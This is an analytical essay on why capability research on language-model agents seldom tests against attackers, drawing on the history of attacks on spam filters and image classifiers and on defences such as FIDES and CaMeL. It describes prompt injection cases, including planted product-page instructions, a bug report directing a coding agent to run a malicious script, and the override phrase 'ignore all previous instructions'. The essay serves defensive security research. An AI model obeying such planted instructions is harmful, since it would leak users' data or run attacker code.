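Many capability researchers may never consider testing against an attacker, whereas the incentive argument assumes that they consider it and decide against it. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur et al., 2023) reports interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers who worked on machine-learning models for companies. Almost none had tested, or thought of testing, a model against an attacker before release, and none reported monitoring for attacks afterwards. Several believed that machine learning and security were completely separate fields. Their companies' machine-learning and security teams had little contact, and it was often unclear who was responsible for defending a model.

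The participants forecast sales, valued property or transcribed calls, and they may differ from researchers who write papers about agents. Mink and colleagues recruited them through a freelancing website and aimed to identify barriers, not to measure how common those barriers are.

Two earlier interview studies found similar problems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) drew on interviews with 28 organisations and concluded that most practitioners had yet to come to terms with attacks on machine learning. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, found that practitioners often confused such attacks with other security threats. But unlike most academic researchers, they considered the security of whole workflows instead of single models. That habit would help with agents, where attacks often arrive through a web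 page or a tool. Both studies came out before prompt injection was named, so awareness may well be higher now.

Publication venues suggest less separation. Silva and Oduro found 97 percent of safety papers at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, where capability papers also appear. But none of the ten conferences they covered specialises in computer security, so the figure leaves out papers published at security conferences.

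Publishing at the same conference doesn't guarantee contact between capability and security researchers either. ICLR handled 18,790 submissions in 2026. Xu and colleagues point out that different topics go to different groups of reviewers, which only partly overlap. A paper presenting a web agent and a paper on attacking one may have no reviewer in common.

Co-authorship would be a more direct measure. Roytburg and Miller used it to study the separation between safety and ethics researchers, and the same method could measure the separation between people who build agents and people who attack them. The two groups overlap somewhat at the largest companies, since researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all develop agents, worked together on *The Attacker Moves Second*.

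### Rival explanations

Incentives are one of at least four possible explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publication incentives | Reviewers give little credit for attack tests, and teams report them mainly when their agent does well | What authors emphasise; acceptance rates by topic |
| Lack of training | Researchers with a security background test attackers more often | Interviews and surveys about awareness |
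| Technical difficulty | Attack tests spread as tools become cheaper and easier to use | Security practices that suit machine learning poorly |
| Deliberate division of labour | Capability researchers leave attacks to specialists and refer readers to their results | Later attacks on WebArena, OSWorld and tau-bench |

The training explanation has had the most direct test, though a very small one. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. A security background correlated with more concern about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of background). For a machine learning background, the p-values were 0.056 and 0.101, which the paper treats as no correlation. With so few people, one or two different answers could have changed that contrast. The team also recruited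 partly at a cybersecurity conference, where people are presumably more worried than average.

According to Mink and colleagues, the survey *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) likewise found that practitioners' prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they saw the threat. It also concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones, so some of the low concern may have been reasonable at the time.

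People who worry about attacks don't necessarily test for them. Security training may make people worry about attacks, or people who already worry may choose to study security. Kakkad and colleagues also gave students at Carnegie Mellon University hacking exercises that involved poisoning a model's training data. The exercises interested the students, but this doesn't show whether they would later test their own systems.

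The review of 100 security agents by Nie and colleagues suggests that researchers can be familiar with security and still omit adversaries. Few of the papers tested the agent against planted text, and only 15 percent of the agents included a component that explicitly criticises or verifies the work. All 100 papers addressed a security problem, so the researchers presumably knew that attackers exist. Some may still have been machine-learning specialists with no security training, so the review weakens lack of training as an explanation but does not rule it out.

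Technical difficulty could explain why few teams run thorough attack tests. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found that many standard security practices are hard to apply to machine learning, including basic ones such as rejecting invalid inputs and patching flaws. A web form can reject the 40th of March as a date, but no comparably simple rule separates an honest product description from a hostile one. Difficulty can't explain why authors leave the benign-input assumption unstated, though, because stating it takes one sentence. Someone could check whether better tools help by counting the capability papers that report attack results in each year since AgentDojo appeared in 2024.

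Later attacks on well-known benchmarks are consistent with a deliberate division of labour, but they could also have happened because capability researchers simply overlooked attackers and other people noticed. If the division were deliberate, the papers should show some sign of it, such as a sentence directing readers to the relevant attack studies. Birhane and colleagues found no such sign on the related subject of harm, where none of the 100 papers they examined explained why it left out negative effects.

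Incentives and lack of training can both explain the omission, and one may cause the other. The practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study learned what their projects, employers and compliance rules required, which almost never included attacks on machine learning, so their lack of training was partly a result of their incentives. If the same is true of agent researchers, a survey would correctly show that untrained people neglect attackers, but a security course might change little while reviewers and employers kept asking only for higher scores. Conference rules are a better test of the incentive explanation, because a new rule can change what reviewers ask for without changing what researchers know.

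## How did earlier areas of machine learning come to consider attackers?

Like agent researchers, people who built spam filters, network intrusion detectors and image classifiers spent years measuring performance mostly without an attacker, until someone showed that a determined opponent could defeat systems with excellent scores. All three fields responded, mostly by changing how they tested defences. There is much less evidence that ordinary performance papers changed.

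### Spam filtering

In 1998 Sahami and colleagues applied a method called naive Bayes to spam, and many popular filters later adopted it. The filter learns from labelled messages how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email. For a new message with words w₁, w₂ and so on, it calculates

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legitimate)]

and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A word that is more common in legitimate email has a negative weight. A spammer can therefore lower the total by adding such words, without changing the sales pitch at all.

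Tom Fawcett of Hewlett-Packard complained in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that researchers generally treated spam as a fixed text-sorting problem. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) made the broader point that essentially all data-mining methods assumed the process that generates the data is independent of what the data miner does. Spammers had already shown this assumption to be false by inserting innocent words, breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation and inventing new tricks whenever the filters caught up. The paper's other examples include merchants who kept changing their websites to frustrate "shopbots", programs that compare prices. These merchants closely resemble the dishonest phone seller, and the paper described them 18 years before prompt injection was named.

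Dalvi and colleagues modelled the problem as a game. Each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that will get the message past the filter, and makes them only if the gain exceeds that penalty. They tried this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each.

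A filter designed with the spammer in mind missed only 93 messages. For each incoming message, it estimated the probability that a spammer had disguised a more obvious spam message. The improvement was smaller when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. The ordinary filter then missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

These results rest on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and methods, and that the spammer does not suspect that the filter accounts for evasion. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer studying the latest filter each time. In the version where the spammer adds words, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words that looked innocent in one round became suspicious in the next because the spammer had used them, then innocent again once the spammer stopped.

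A year later, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. The attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. It starts with one blocked message and one accepted message and changes words one at a time until the filter's decision changes, which produces a borderline message. Adding a word to a borderline spam message then shows whether that word helps. Lowd and Meek proved that if all changes count equally, the attacker can find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes, without needing an impractical number of tests.

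They tried the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. A maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression, missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes when both blocked the same share of legitimate email. But it was easier to fool, as an attacker choosing words from a dictionary typically needed 10 word changes to get past it, compared with 23 for naive Bayes. Those figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which happened more often with the maximum entropy filter. Two filters are too few to establish a rule, but they show that better accuracy did not guarantee better resistance to attack.

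*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek from the same year, observed that most evaluations of spam filters ignored the adversary. An attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them.

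The best remedy they found was to retrain the filter often, which meant reacting to attacks that had already happened. A shared test did not solve the problem either. Many filters did well in the 2005 Spam Track at TREC, a US series of shared tests for text-search systems. But Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) described how spammers could exploit the way one popular filter counted repeated words.

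Spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where word-based filters could not read it. Developers responded by extracting the text from the images. Spammers then added visual noise to defeat the extraction, and developers trained filters on the images' appearance. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount this exchange in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, and argue that designers should instead simulate likely attacks before releasing a system.

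### Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detector looks for attackers, so its test data nearly always include attacks. The field's weak assumption was that attacks recorded in a laboratory would resemble those on a live network. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) traces criticism of such experiments back about two decades and singles out a 2010 study by Sommer and Paxson as seminal. That study added two problems to the earlier criticism: a gap between the traffic a detector finds unusual and the traffic that is malicious, and unrealistic baselines for comparison.

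An older problem is that when attacks are rare, most of a detector's warnings can be wrong even if its detection and false alarm rates look excellent. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless events, and that harmless events outnumber attacks by 100 to one. Among 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless events, it will catch 99 attacks and raise 100 false alarms.

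Arp and colleagues found that poor experiments were still misleading researchers a decade after Sommer and Paxson. They re-examined Kitsune, a detector built from several neural networks, using a recording of a simulated infection by Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet of data. They compared it with a rule that only checked whether the number of packets in a ten-second window was unusually high or low. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the rule caught 99.6 percent of malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2 percent.

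The rule did so well because the recorded infection produced a great deal of traffic and all harmless activity seemed to stop when it began. Arp and colleagues don't suggest using the rule on a real network, where an attack would probably be a tiny share of the traffic.

A recorded attack also cannot adapt to the detector, whereas an intruder who knew that the detector was counting packets could presumably send them more slowly. A dataset full of attacks can therefore still leave out the adversary, as can an agent benchmark that runs the same planted instruction against every model. Intrusion detection researchers had attacks in their data from the beginning, which may have made it harder to notice that the adversary was missing.

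### When the study of attacks began

Biggio and Roli date the first work on attacks against machine learning to Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 research on spam. By 2006 Barreno and colleagues had published a general classification of such attacks, and in 2007 NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, hosted a workshop on the subject. Many accounts start later, with image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a deep neural network misidentify it, and their paper attracted wide attention in 2014. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about the field is that it began that year.

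Biggio and Roli have a stake in the correction, since it gives more credit to their own earlier research. But the dates are easy to check, and the spam papers describe attackers, threat models and successful attacks. Only the study of attacks on deep networks began around 2013.

A neglected episode from that year shows how a weak attack can mislead careful researchers. Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack got past one version only 0.025 percent of the time, and they suspected that the detector's nonlinear mathematics made it hard to reverse-engineer. Biggio and colleagues suspected that the attack was too weak, because it would mainly have worked on simpler, linear detectors. They used the gradient, which measures how a system's output changes as each part of its input changes, to move step by step towards an input that the system would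 misclassify. This defeated nonlinear classifiers too. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

Szegedy and colleagues found their attack while trying to understand what image networks had learned. For a picture x that a network f classifies correctly, they looked for the smallest change that would alter the answer:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

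where d measures the difference between two pictures. They expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of the object. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. Nobody had to be attacking image classifiers for this to be alarming, because it suggested that the networks did not recognise objects in the way their accuracy scores implied.

Researchers then spent years rediscovering ideas from the earlier work. For example, a defence called distillation failed when attackers trained a substitute model, developed an attack on it and used that attack against the original. Biggio and his colleagues had already described attacks through substitute models in 2013. They say the duplication happened because research on deep networks developed largely independently of the older security research. Interviewers later found a similar split between machine-learning and security staff in companies.

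### Defences for image classifiers

By late 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on the subject from the previous two years. Many proposed defences, and other researchers soon broke most of them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods from seven papers, published within about a year, for detecting altered images. They defeated all ten by designing an attack for each. Many failed even when the attacker did not know which method was in use.

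*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year and circumvented seven of them. Standard attacks follow the gradient to find images that fool the classifier. Some of the defences only made the gradient useless for this search, so the images still existed but standard attacks could no longer find them. The paper introduced three techniques for getting around such defences. The PDF case was similar, but these defences had passed peer review at a top conference.

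The next year, Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers had quickly shown that the evaluations of most proposed defences were incorrect or incomplete, and published practical advice on how to do better. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues drew on the experience of breaking defences to write guidelines for researchers on attacking their own defences before publishing them. In the background chapter of his doctoral dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), Brian Bell writes that this greatly reduced the number of poor defences that attracted attention. It also showed how difficult it is to build a good general defence. Adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacked images, was one of the few defences to keep any advantage.

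Those guidelines came about six years after the discovery by Szegedy and colleagues, and they were for authors who claimed to have a defence. Nothing in this history shows that an ordinary paper announcing a more accurate image classifier also had to report the classifier's accuracy under attack. If agent research follows the same course, defence papers will get much better tests while capability papers stay as they are.

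### Security papers that overlook attacks on their own models

Even security researchers have overlooked attacks on their own machine learning systems. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years, all of which used machine learning for security tasks such as detecting malware, finding software vulnerabilities and identifying online scams. They checked the papers for ten common mistakes. One was an inappropriate threat model, meaning that the researchers had not considered the security of the machine learning itself, which left the system exposed to attacks such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to evade it.

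More than half of the 30 papers had this problem at least partly. Two reviewers examined each paper independently, a third helped settle disagreements, and the authors got the benefit of the doubt. A paper counted as free of the problem if its authors had narrowed their claims to allow for it. The count is therefore probably conservative, though "at least partly" includes papers whose authors had dealt with some of the danger.

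Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers to represent a range of topics rather than at random, so the true share across all such research could be higher or lower. The question did not arise for some of the papers, and others describe attacks themselves, such as working out from encrypted traffic which websites someone visits.

The team also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their views and heard from 49, who had worked on 13 of the 30 papers. Respondents agreed most strongly that laboratory-only tests (92 percent) and ignoring how rare attacks are (77 percent) were common mistakes in the field. Arp and colleagues list four mistakes that drew especially strong agreement, and inappropriate threat models are not among them. The papers themselves discussed only 22 percent of the instances the team found across all ten mistakes.

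These results make it harder to blame the omission on ignorance of security. The researchers published at security conferences and were building systems that criminals would want to evade. The review of security agents by Nie and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Sixteen years after Dalvi and colleagues described the problem, Arp and colleagues still felt the need to write that testing against an adversary is "not an add-on but rather a mandatory component" of security research.

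### Do agents repeat the pattern?

The table shows when researchers got early results, published the first attacks and agreed on some common way of testing. The dates are approximate because "first" depends on what one counts. Intrusion detection is missing because the history above covers criticism of its experiments and gives no clear date for a first attack on a learned detector.

| | Spam filters | Deep image classifiers | Language-model agents |
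|---|---|---|---|
| Early capability result | 1998, naive Bayes filter | 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues' network | No agreed date |
| First attacks in research | 2004, added words | 2013, altered pixels | 2022, instructions in a prompt; 2023, instructions on a web page |
| Common test or guidelines | 2005, a shared test of many filters | 2019–2020, guidelines for testing defences | 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo |

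Research on attacks followed the first naive Bayes spam filter by about six years, although spammers themselves were much quicker. For deep image classifiers the gap was about a year, and for agents there may have been none. Goodside and Willison publicised prompt injection in September 2022. The papers covered by two large reviews of agent research, by Meimandi and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues, all date from January 2023 or later, so the researchers could have read about the attack before publishing. The developers of the first spam filters had no comparable warning from the research literature.

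Agent researchers also got common tests sooner. They had benchmarks with an attacker about two years after prompt injection was named, whereas image researchers waited five or six years for good guidelines. The comparison is inexact, because a benchmark with fixed attacks is easier to produce than agreement on how to attack a defence properly. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that agent research was still making the old mistake of not attacking defences properly in 2025.

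Like researchers in the earlier fields, agent researchers have tested defences weakly, but they waited less time for a shared attack benchmark. The earlier researchers could reasonably say that they tested without an attacker because nobody had yet shown how to attack such a system, a justification that few agent papers have.

### Actions, plain language and early products

The earlier cases are an imperfect guide to agents, partly because agents take actions. When a spam filter misses a message, someone receives unwanted mail. Dalvi and colleagues scored this as a minor loss, between a tenth and a thousandth of the loss from blocking a legitimate message. An agent that fails might send a shopper's address to a stranger or pay for the wrong phone. An attack success rate that is tolerable for spam could therefore be unacceptable for an agent with access to a bank account.

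Attacking an agent also takes no mathematics. The phone seller can just type a sentence, whereas an attacker who wants to alter a picture invisibly usually needs the gradient, either from the target or from a substitute model. Capability researchers could therefore run a basic test with a few planted instructions and no security training. Thorough testing is harder than it is for images, because text changes a word at a time and an attacker can't refine it through small, continuous adjustments. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that automated attacks used to beat humans at finding the worst input for an image classifier, while people are still better at finding attacks on language models. Automated attackers have since improved and now often succeed against agents, but the 2025 contest with human attackers also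 found that people did better.

Image researchers could also agree on a simple limit, such as changing no pixel by more than 8 parts in 255. The limit was never a realistic description of an attacker, but it let them compare defences. Rando and colleagues see no equivalent for planted instructions, since an attacker can write anything, hide it in harmless text or spread it over several messages. They conclude that even a reasonable threat model is difficult to establish. That seems too pessimistic in cases like the phone search. It is easy to specify what the seller can edit and see, even though nobody can list every sentence the seller might write.

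Companies also released products while the research was young. Greshake and colleagues attacked Bing's chat service in early 2023, a year before AgentDojo existed. Like spam filters, agents had real users and real attackers from early on, whereas the first attacks on image classifiers took place in laboratories.

Early products give companies a practical reason to test against attackers, and the largest developers now do. But these products also make results harder to reproduce. As Rando and colleagues note, developers can add filters or retrain a model without telling anyone, so a researcher who repeats an attack six months later may be testing a different system. In 2025 they could also complain that few open models worked well as agents. This is less of an obstacle now because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading commercial ones.

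### What veterans of the earlier work say

Rando and colleagues are well placed to compare the two periods, because they include Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break many of the image defences, and Florian Tramèr, who led the work on the 2020 guidelines. In a paper first posted in February 2025 and since published at ICML, they warn that another decade of research on attacks may fail to produce meaningful progress. They say that even the simple problem of small changes to pictures remains largely unsolved. Research on language models has moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

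They do give agent research some credit. AgentDojo and similar environments can precisely measure an attack's success and the agent's usefulness. The attacker's aim is often clear too, such as getting the agent to send an email. This is a little inconsistent with their summary table, which lists defining success among the difficulties for prompt injection, because it is easy to check whether an email was sent. Defining success is a much bigger problem for jailbreaks, where someone has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful.

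Rando and colleagues' main complaint about prompt injection is that researchers still rely on attacks written by hand, such as telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. Developers then train models to resist the attacks they know about. Image researchers learned that resisting known attacks is little evidence that a model will resist new ones. Rando and colleagues also think many studies still use simplified simulations with a language model as judge, because realistic environments are expensive to build.

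One of several objections they consider is that models have clearly become harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of average cases but say that the worst case has barely improved. Later results support this distinction, though the worst case may have improved more than they claimed. Single attempts now rarely work on the newest models, which is real progress, but attackers who can make dozens of attempts still often succeed, so the models remain far less secure than a bank would want.

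Another objection is that research has become harder because people are finally working on real security problems instead of toy ones. Rando and colleagues reply that toy problems let researchers measure progress, and that a field unable to solve a limited problem has little hope of solving a vague one. But image researchers worked on a clear, limited problem for a decade without solving it, so clarity alone isn't enough. It did let them find out quickly when a defence had failed, which researchers still can't do for many agent defences.

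Rando and colleagues also worry about secrecy. Companies increasingly protect models with several layers of filters and do not disclose the details. This may well stop attacks, and they agree that it has protected users, but outsiders cannot test the system properly. Secrecy also affects capability research, because a university group that tests its agent under attack may be measuring a commercial provider's hidden filter as much as its own design.

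Rando and colleagues advise that every paper on attacks should make clear whether it aims to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers should judge it by that aim. A practical attack can be worth publishing even if nobody can define the harm exactly, while a scientific study needs a precisely defined problem. Neither aim describes a paper whose main result is a better shopping agent, so the researchers who write it could agree with all of this advice and still conclude that it doesn't apply to them.

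## When is it reasonable to test agents without an adversary?

A team with a better shopping agent could have several good reasons to leave dishonest sellers out of its tests, each of which holds for some papers. The team might argue that honest pages give the cleanest measure of skill, or that its agent will never read text written by strangers. It might leave security to specialists, or to the engineers who decide what a finished product may do. It could also point out that researchers who invent attackers often invent the wrong ones.

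### Measuring skill on its own

Testing without an adversary is reasonable when a team wants to know whether a new planning method helps, because the agent can't fail by obeying instructions that a seller planted in a page. Security researchers also need the score without attacks, to measure how much an attack lowers it. An agent that completes 50 percent of tasks under attack has lost little if it normally completes 52 percent, but a lot if it normally completes 95 percent.

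That is a strong reason to run the benign test but a weak reason to run only that test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, asks authors to state a score's intended interpretation and use before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability. A benign score can show that one planner is better than another at finding cheap phones, but not that shoppers should trust either planner. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes benchmark success and value in deployment as systematically disconnected.

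How much the attacker matters depends partly on how often one turns up. If hostile pages affect a share q of tasks, B is the benign score and A is the score under attack, the expected completion rate is

(1 − q)B + qA

Comparing agents by B alone assumes that an attacker is never present (q = 0). In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), co-author Ian Goodfellow comments that this assumption is usually too optimistic, and that assuming an attacker is always present is usually too pessimistic. Suppose one agent scores 80 percent without an attack and 20 percent with one, and a second scores 75 and 60. The second is better once q exceeds 5/45, or about 11 percent. The paper also reproduces a real comparison, in which an image classifier with a defence called ALP was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using a particular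 method were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

A team that expects few attackers may therefore be right to choose the less resistant agent, but it can't know without an estimate of A. The formula also weights all failures equally, but a stolen address does more harm than a missed bargain, so the real threshold for a shopping agent is probably lower.

### Agents that strangers cannot reach

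Some agents have no contact with the open web. Hong and colleagues describe domain-specific agents that have only the tools for one job, such as an airline agent that can look up and refund tickets but can't browse or run arbitrary code. A phone seller can't reach such an agent, but the airline's customers can, and the earlier tests with a lying passenger showed how much they can get from it by lying.

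*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes two partly sealed systems. One is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. The paper treats the leaflets as trustworthy because the industry is heavily regulated, but assumes some users will try to coax illegal statements out of the chatbot, for instance about competitors' drugs. The other is a furniture shop's assistant that reads the company's own documents. If those documents don't include product reviews, the risk of planted text is low, partly because the company could probably trace the employee responsible.

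The argument is sound when it covers every source of text the agent reads. It is easy to misuse, though, because many benchmarks, including WebArena, are sealed off from outsiders even when the agents they test are meant for the open web. The argument should rest on whether strangers could reach the agent in its intended use.

### Leaving security to specialists

A planning researcher with no experience attacking systems will probably write an attack too weak to be informative. Security specialists would write better ones, but they need realistic tasks to test them on, and capability researchers are good at building those.

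Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. The average AgentDojo task takes about three and a half steps. *AgentDyn* introduces 60 harder tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, which average seven steps. Each of these requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checkout.

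Defences that had barely reduced task completion on AgentDojo reduced it sharply on the new tasks. An undefended agent running on GPT-4o completed 53 percent of these tasks when no attack was present. Adding the PIGuard filter cut this to 10 percent, because the filter could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. The specially trained Meta SecAlign model completed 55 percent, though attacks on it still succeeded 9 percent of the time.

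*AgentDyn* has the opposite weakness from a capability benchmark, and concedes that its attacks are weak against the latest models. Leaving security to specialists would work well if capability teams released environments where others could plant text, and specialists then attacked the best agents on the hardest tasks. But the two communities seem too separate for anyone to count on this.

### Permissions and separation

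Security engineers can protect an agent even if every trick still works on its model. The simplest way is to limit the agent's permissions. A shopping agent without access to the user's address can't reveal it. *Design Patterns* proposes the general rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

Many useful agents need both private data and strangers' text, so engineers split the work between two models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, add the meeting to a calendar. Their system, FIDES, can do this as follows:

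1. The planning model calls the tool that fetches the emails. The software stores their text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a second, quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. This model has no tools and can answer only yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
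4. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable, and the software fills in the details.

An email containing the instruction "forward this inbox to me" reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. But the email could still contain details of a made-up meeting. Likewise, this design would stop the phone seller from collecting addresses but not from lying about a price.

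CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a complete program before any model reads untrusted text, and the software checks where data came from before running a tool. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, CaMeL allows a payment only if the recipient's details came from the user. On the *AgentDyn* tasks, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed none of the tasks. Its failure to complete them was almost inevitable because every task required a change of plan and CaMeL's plan is fixed. The result shows which jobs CaMeL can't do, but provides little evidence of how much it hinders an agent on simpler ones.

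Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure how their policies affect the completion of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. The policies block consequential actions, such as bank transfers, once untrusted text has reached the planner. Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner, and none succeeded with them. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

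| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary planner, no policies | Ordinary planner, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, completion fell from 84 percent to 42 percent for the ordinary planner and 50 percent for FIDES. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead doubled to 16 points. The perfect security result somewhat overstates FIDES's protection, because the team labelled data as untrusted wherever the benchmark had an attack. A company would have to work out which fields an attacker could reach.

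The drop in task completion also depends on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo using the same enforcement system. Agents completed 62.5 percent of tasks under a policy based on where data came from and 33.2 percent under the FIDES policy.

Newer models still need such controls. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) simulated the worst case by making part of an agent obey the attacker outright. With Claude Opus 4.7 and no policies, 310 of 735 injections succeeded. Policies lowered task completion here too, because they blocked some legitimate actions.

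In narrow jobs, an agent can be protected without completing fewer tasks. In benchmarks for customer service, in-car assistants and medical records, Hong and colleagues found that ordinary code could enforce 74 percent of the security and safety requirements. Most needed only a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Task completion stayed the same or improved, possibly because a blocked agent gets an error message and tries something else.

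Security depends largely on the deployed system, but a paper on planning can still model the restrictions that system would impose. In the Slack tasks, changing the planner while keeping the same model and policies raised completion from 20 to 48 percent. A planner that works very well with full permissions may be useless under the restrictions that make it safe, and a benign test with full permissions can't reveal this.

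### Attackers who exist only in papers

Research on image classifiers shows how much effort researchers can waste defending against an unrealistic attacker. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed defences against small changes to pictures and found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random picture and may alter it only slightly, often on the assumption that people must not notice the change. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to obey such rules and found no compelling example. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly changing how it looks.

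The rules also encouraged defences of doubtful value. Many increased errors on ordinary pictures. The best defence for handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it under the standard rules, but Gilmer and colleagues typically fooled it in six tries by drawing a line across the digit.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found no incident in a public database of AI failures that involved the gradient methods common in research. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at some of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades.

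They also reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning, although companies often combine it with simpler methods. Only three gave any cost in money. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, but this can be misleading. In a 2021 phishing contest, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

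Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove real attackers never compute gradients. Their phishing sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would tend to miss the best attacks, which make the detector confidently wrong. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) nevertheless repeats their conclusion for network intrusion and adds that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

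This is a good argument against far-fetched attackers, and both teams use it to ask for realistic ones. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter designed to catch the deliberate misspellings that spammers were actually using. The realistic attack on an agent is also crude: a sentence typed into a product description. An automated search that makes hundreds of attempts per task is easier to dismiss as unrealistic, but a seller who can test attacks beforehand could run one.

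### A test in three parts

Taken together, these arguments suggest that a capability paper needs an adversary when three things are true of the use it describes:

- The agent reads content that other people can write, meaning anyone except those who rely on it.
- The agent can act with consequences. A written answer counts if somebody will spend money or make a decision because of it.
- The paper claims that the agent is fit for that use, and not merely that it scores higher than another agent.

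A team can reasonably avoid the third condition by claiming less, because readers then know what the score means. A team that avoids the second by restricting the agent's permissions should report the benign score with those restrictions on, because they can lower it substantially.

Suppose an agent writes proofs using a fixed library, has no internet access, and submits each proof to a checking program. Nobody outside the project can write anything the agent reads, and the checker rejects faulty proofs whatever caused the fault. Testing this agent without an adversary is reasonable, even if a paper about the agent claims that mathematicians can use it. It would not be reasonable if the agent could download other people's papers or software packages.

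A coding agent that works on public repositories may read bug reports filed by anyone. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) describes a report whose instructions for reproducing the bug tell the agent to download and run a script, which could steal passwords or alter the code. Running the script looks like part of the job, and human programmers fall for the same trick.

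Protecting this agent makes it less useful. It can't fix its plan in advance, because each failed test determines what to try next. Asking the programmer to approve every sensitive step defeats much of the purpose of using an agent, and even then, an agent under an attacker's control could add a malicious package to the code for the programmer to install. The safest option in *Design Patterns* shows the agent only a strictly formatted summary of outside code, with no explanations or examples. A paper needs an attacker in its tests if it claims that such an agent is ready for public projects, but not if it compares two methods of repairing archived bugs.

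An email assistant can send, move or delete messages, and anyone who knows its address can write to it. Almost all papers would present such an agent as a tool for real inboxes, so it will nearly always meet all three conditions.

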